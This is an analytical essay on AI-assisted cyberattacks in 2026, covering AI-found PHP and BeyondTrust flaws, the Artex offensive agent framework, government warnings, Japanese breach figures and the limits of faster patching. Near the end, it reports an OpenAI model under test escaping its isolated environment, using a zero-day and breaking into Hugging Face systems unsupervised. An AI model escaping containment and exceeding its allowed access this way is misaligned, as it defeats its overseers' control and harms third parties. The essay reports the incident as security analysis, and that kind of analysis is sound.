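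Companies are fixing far more flaws than attackers are known to use, which people who expect defenders to gain first can cite as evidence. Garrity agreed in July that access to the strongest models was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But the counts don't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. If defenders fixed 50,000 extra flaws in 2026 and attackers would otherwise have found and used 1% of them, the fixes would have prevented the exploitation of 500 flaws, about as many as VulnCheck recorded in half a year. The catalogues would look the same if attackers would have used none of them.

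Sceptics had their best evidence in the summer, when Garrity's half-year report called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available" and described its impact as real but modest. Exploited flaws had risen by 10% over six months while disclosures grew by 45%, which supports that description. The later totals make it harder to defend, since VulnCheck had listed 54% more exploited flaws by mid-November than in all of 2025. Sceptics can still argue that a longer list need not mean more harm, because many of the additions may reflect attacks on small websites or attempts against decoys.

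## The attacks of autumn 2026

The catalogues of exploited flaws do not record how each break-in began, so they cannot show whether an earlier patch would have prevented it. For several attacks in 2026, enough detail is available to check. In some, attackers targeted flaws that AI had found and researchers had published. In others, they used free AI tools to break into live networks, often without needing a software flaw.

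### Flaws that AI found before the attacks

An AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw CVE-2026-1731, and Google saw six groups of attackers exploit it within a week of disclosure, the first within four days. An owner who updated in the first day or two would probably have avoided all six, provided the fix was out by then, but taking the 43 days that was typical in 2025 would have given them more than a month to get in.

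The two PHP flaws were a bigger test because most websites run on PHP. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about the underlying mistake since 2024 but had found no way to exploit it and no good fix. In July 2026 Calif, a Californian security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's models at the Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a Calif researcher identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August and that OpenAI's researchers did so the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found its first flaw independently on 19 August, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026).

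Three teams found much the same problem within weeks, which supports Chauvin's guess that people who run similar models over the same code will find many of the same flaws. Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, says he used no special models and only tools that others could get. He also warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", so an amateur might have missed these bugs. But a skilled criminal could have found them during the two months that PHP's developers spent on the fix, which required major changes to the core of the language. Details leaked on 20 October, and the developers released the fix on the 21st, a day ahead of schedule.

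Defenders had used the two months to prepare. Linux distributors received the patches before the public did, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and the internet company Cloudflare switched on filters against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Britain's NCSC told owners to consider taking offline any system they could not fix at once. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). The British government took 32 of its own services offline, mostly as a precaution.

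The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays Cloudflare's reports of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. Yet by 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack, and Austin thought exploitation did not yet look widespread. Amazon said attackers were already exploiting the flaw broadly. Both accounts can be true if Amazon counted attempts. CISA's catalogue also counts attempts, so its listing of the flaws on 26 October does not show that anyone got in. Many attempts may have failed because an attacker has to fit the attack to the exact build of PHP on each server.

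A good fix in 2024 would have removed the mistake before anyone could exploit it. The fix of 21 October protected owners who could install it, but 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The developers published source code corrections for three of the older versions, which help only owners who can build PHP themselves or whose supplier builds it for them. Two days after the release, Cloudflare warned of a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions. Many sites therefore depend on filters like Cloudflare's until their owners upgrade.

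Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Leaving such flaws alone would have kept sites safe only until a criminal ran a similar AI search, and Austin's account suggests that the tools for one were already on sale.

### Artex and similar tools

Security teams test their defences by breaking into their own networks. In 2026 programmers released several free programs that direct AI models through most of that work. Government agencies call them agentic offensive frameworks, and attackers use them too. The best known is Artex, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that criminals had used Artex. The developer withdrew it the next day, saying it was only for authorised tests. Copies and a commercial version still circulate.

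Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Restrictions on the strongest American models therefore did little to prevent these attacks.

Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet by early November. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that this count does not show how many of the panels belonged to criminals. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is higher because many sit behind firewalls.

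Three agencies issued four warnings in just over three weeks. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using Artex since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this was the fastest case, not the average. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

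CISA followed with a warning on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, but that it did not say how many or name the agencies. On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from Artex to all tools of its kind. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the notice announced no arrests and identified no attackers.

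The agencies agree that these attacks have increased, but they have published no counts that would show by how much. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes four campaigns for which better figures exist.

| Campaign | Targets | Known result | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, October | Over 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 broken into | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, according to Microsoft |
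| Espionage in 14 countries | Over 200 organisations | At least nine broken into | Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, according to CrowdStrike |
| South Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Data on about 67,000 people stolen | A Chinese speaker, probably seeking money, according to CrowdStrike |
| South Korean gang | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen | Police arrested seven suspects |

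ConnectWise makes software that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. The attackers tried to access 2,250 customers, as IBTimes UK explains, though Infosecurity Magazine describes them as customers the attackers had gained access to. The known success rate was about 7% in this attack and under 5% in the espionage campaign, and both could rise as more victims find out. At such rates, a team that could try only 20 targets would break into one or two, so a tool that lets attackers make many attempts with little effort matters more than one that makes each attempt better.

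An earlier patch would probably not have helped most of the victims whose cases are known in any detail. The attackers reached ConnectWise's customers through an application's compromised identities, so updating the customers' own computers would not have kept them out. A patch could have helped only at ConnectWise, and only if the attackers obtained those identities through a flaw there. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in its attribution of that campaign, which it bases on the use of Artex and instructions written in Chinese, according to Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*.

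The AI agents' records are an unreliable guide to the number of other victims. Amazon's decoy systems recorded Artex agents at work between 3 October and 5 November, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

The volume of attacks seems to have strained both sides. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that security companies had more requests for help than they could handle, and that one gang told an American company offering to pay, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is one anecdote, but it fits Chauvin's argument that attackers used to lack labour. AI may have moved the labour shortage from breaking in to collecting the money.

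### Breaches of government systems

In November attackers broke into a system that the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to analyse public information. Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* repeats a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that the attackers reached no classified information. But some of the data came from commercial suppliers and can reveal sensitive details when combined. Attackers also reportedly got into the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police use to check warrants, and into systems at the Department of Agriculture.

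Officials suspect that the attackers used Artex and had links to China, but no American agency has publicly confirmed either. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November alert did not connect Artex to these breaches. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* lists the use of Artex among the early signs that point to China. That is weak evidence, because anyone can download the program and a South Korean gang used it too. Earlier espionage against the same agencies is a better reason for suspicion. China denies involvement.

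Attackers have also breached European governments. The European Commission had to take its staff payroll and medical reimbursement systems offline after an attack in which the intruders reportedly used Artex. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers using AI had broken into the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently without taking personal data.

Officials have not said how the attackers got in, so it is hard to tell whether a patch would have stopped the American breaches. According to the New York Times, as cited in Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, tools like Artex flood their targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. If the attackers entered that way, patching sooner might have kept them out.

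The breaches also overlapped with outages in November that hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control, and that many people blamed on AI. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults. TechRadar suggests that many of the outages happened because organisations rushed out updates to keep ahead of attackers. If so, fast patching caused part of the visible damage that month. Hospitals and factories test updates slowly to avoid this risk.

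### Japan's breach reports

Japanese companies must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government body, about leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble*, an article on the news site Nippon.com, the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. From April to mid-October it received 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year.

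The increase began before October but then became much steeper. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 163 reports for May and 303 for September. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. Four breaches in October affected more than 10 million people each, compared with one in August and one in September.

These figures are the best official measure of victims from that autumn, but they do not count break-ins, since one attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers. The often-quoted total of 260 million people affected since April is more than twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for each breach that affected them.

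A private survey shows a smaller jump. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026), also on Nippon.com, reports that the market research firm MM Research Institute counted 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September, and a total of 485 by 13 October. The daily rate rose roughly 40%, from about 1.7 through September to 2.4 in October, while the commission's daily rate rose fivefold. The firm may record leaks later than the commission does, or the commission's figure may include many customers of a few suppliers. In the survey, 36% of the leaks up to September involved an outside party such as a contractor or cloud provider.

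AI's role in Japan is also only suspected. *Double Trouble* says only that people think attackers used AI in many of the breaches. The suspicion is reasonable because the steep rise came in the weeks when attackers were using Artex heavily in neighbouring South Korea, but the timing does not prove it.

Patches would have prevented some of these leaks, though probably not most. Among small and medium-sized firms, MM Research Institute found that ransomware on servers was the most common category, followed by hijacked accounts and break-ins through software flaws. Ransomware can enter through a flaw or a stolen password, so it is unclear from the survey how many victims an update would have protected.

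### What the British agency found

The NCSC's report of 24 November addresses the question most directly. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools give a typical attacker no new ability. According to UA.News, the centre went further and said that attackers were not using known unpatched flaws. They guessed passwords and took advantage of systems that owners had left open to the internet and other mistakes that had built up over years of neglect. Some of the break-ins disrupted the victims' work.

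If the weaknesses were just old, patching could still have closed many of them, but if none were unpatched flaws, installing every update on the day it came out would have prevented none of these attacks. The FBI's December notice partly supports the second, stronger claim. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the notice describes attackers combining several small configuration mistakes until they control a system.

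CISA's position is closer to the weaker statement. It said that the tools do not change which flaws attackers target, and its recommendations included patching high-risk flaws, which suggests that unpatched flaws played some part. The New York Times' description of Artex also contradicts the stronger statement. The most likely explanation is that the tools try whatever weaknesses they find, and that the organisations in the British incidents happened to have easier ways in.

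Longer records show a mixture of causes. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the National Cyber Security Centre's finding that most successful attacks rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deceiving people. Verizon's study of the year to October 2025 found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations* (Jones, 2026) presents this as a warning about patching. Jones works for Tanium, which sells tools for managing company computers. The other 69% of breaches began in other ways.

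### What faster patching cannot prevent

The British finding shows that some attacks do not require software flaws, so the dispute over whether exploitation or patching comes first does not apply to them. The number of victims could rise even if every flaw were patched in time.

A simple calculation shows how much patching can achieve when there are other ways in. Let *u* be the chance that attackers find an unpatched flaw at an organisation, and *w* the chance that they find a weak password, an exposed service or a configuration mistake. If the two are independent, the chance that they find at least one way in is

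1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose *u* is 10% and *w* is 20%. The total is 28%, and perfect patching lowers it to 20%. Now suppose AI tools search so much more thoroughly that *w* doubles to 40%, although the organisations have made no new mistakes. The total is 46%, and perfect patching lowers it only to 40%. In this example, even perfect patching by every owner cannot bring the risk back to where it was before AI.

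Defenders also lose their main advantages against this kind of weakness. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers with one update, but nobody can change the guessable passwords of thousands of companies that way. AI searches of source code do not find these weaknesses either, because the mistakes are in how each owner set up the software, so every owner has to find them separately.

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would make obscure software worth attacking. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems makes a similar argument about obscure companies, since an AI agent can examine a small firm's forgotten web pages as closely as a bank's.

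Roth recommends removing every service, account and connection that an organisation does not need. Switzerland's cyber security centre advises organisations to test their own networks regularly, which they can do with the same free tools. Both remedies need staff, however, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that some old industrial systems cannot support modern security controls. The organisations least able to patch are therefore also likely to leave these other ways in open.

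Detection has not made up for this so far. Today's hacking tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so they set off alarms, but Roth says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. The FBI now wants organisations to let software isolate a machine or cancel stolen passwords before staff review the decision.

### Whether the pattern will last

The British finding may describe only the least-equipped attackers. An attacker who connects a free tool to a cheap model will break into easy targets. Better-equipped groups may be using new flaws that nobody else has noticed. Victims detect and report the noisy attacks, so a national agency will tend to see those first.

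Some evidence supports this reply. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a November report by Google, which found that attackers were increasingly using AI to turn published patches into exploits and to attack internet servers "without human intervention". An accident in July also showed that an agent can do much more than guess passwords. Jones describes how an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment, used a zero-day and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It carried out more than 17,000 actions in under five days with nobody directing it.

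Capable attackers also choose easy ways in because they work. State-sponsored groups and extortion gangs both use these tools, according to Help Net Security, and Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda are not amateurs. Allodi and colleagues' account of the work-averse attacker predicts this choice, since nobody has a reason to use an exploit on a company with a guessable password.

The finding may also describe only the first months, since it covers September to November 2026, when the tools were new and most organisations had not yet responded to them. If owners remove the easy ways in, attackers will need to exploit flaws more often, and the open-weight models they rely on are getting better at this. The speed of patching would then matter more than it did that autumn. The NCSC expects slower change, according to Boston 25 News, and forecasts that up to 2028 attackers are more likely to use AI to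 expand existing methods than to find new flaws.

The reply therefore holds only if owners remove the easier ways in, because attackers won't move on to flaws until then. Even after WannaCry, some owners had not patched when NotPetya arrived. Weak passwords and forgotten services get less publicity than WannaCry did, and software makers don't send reminders about them.
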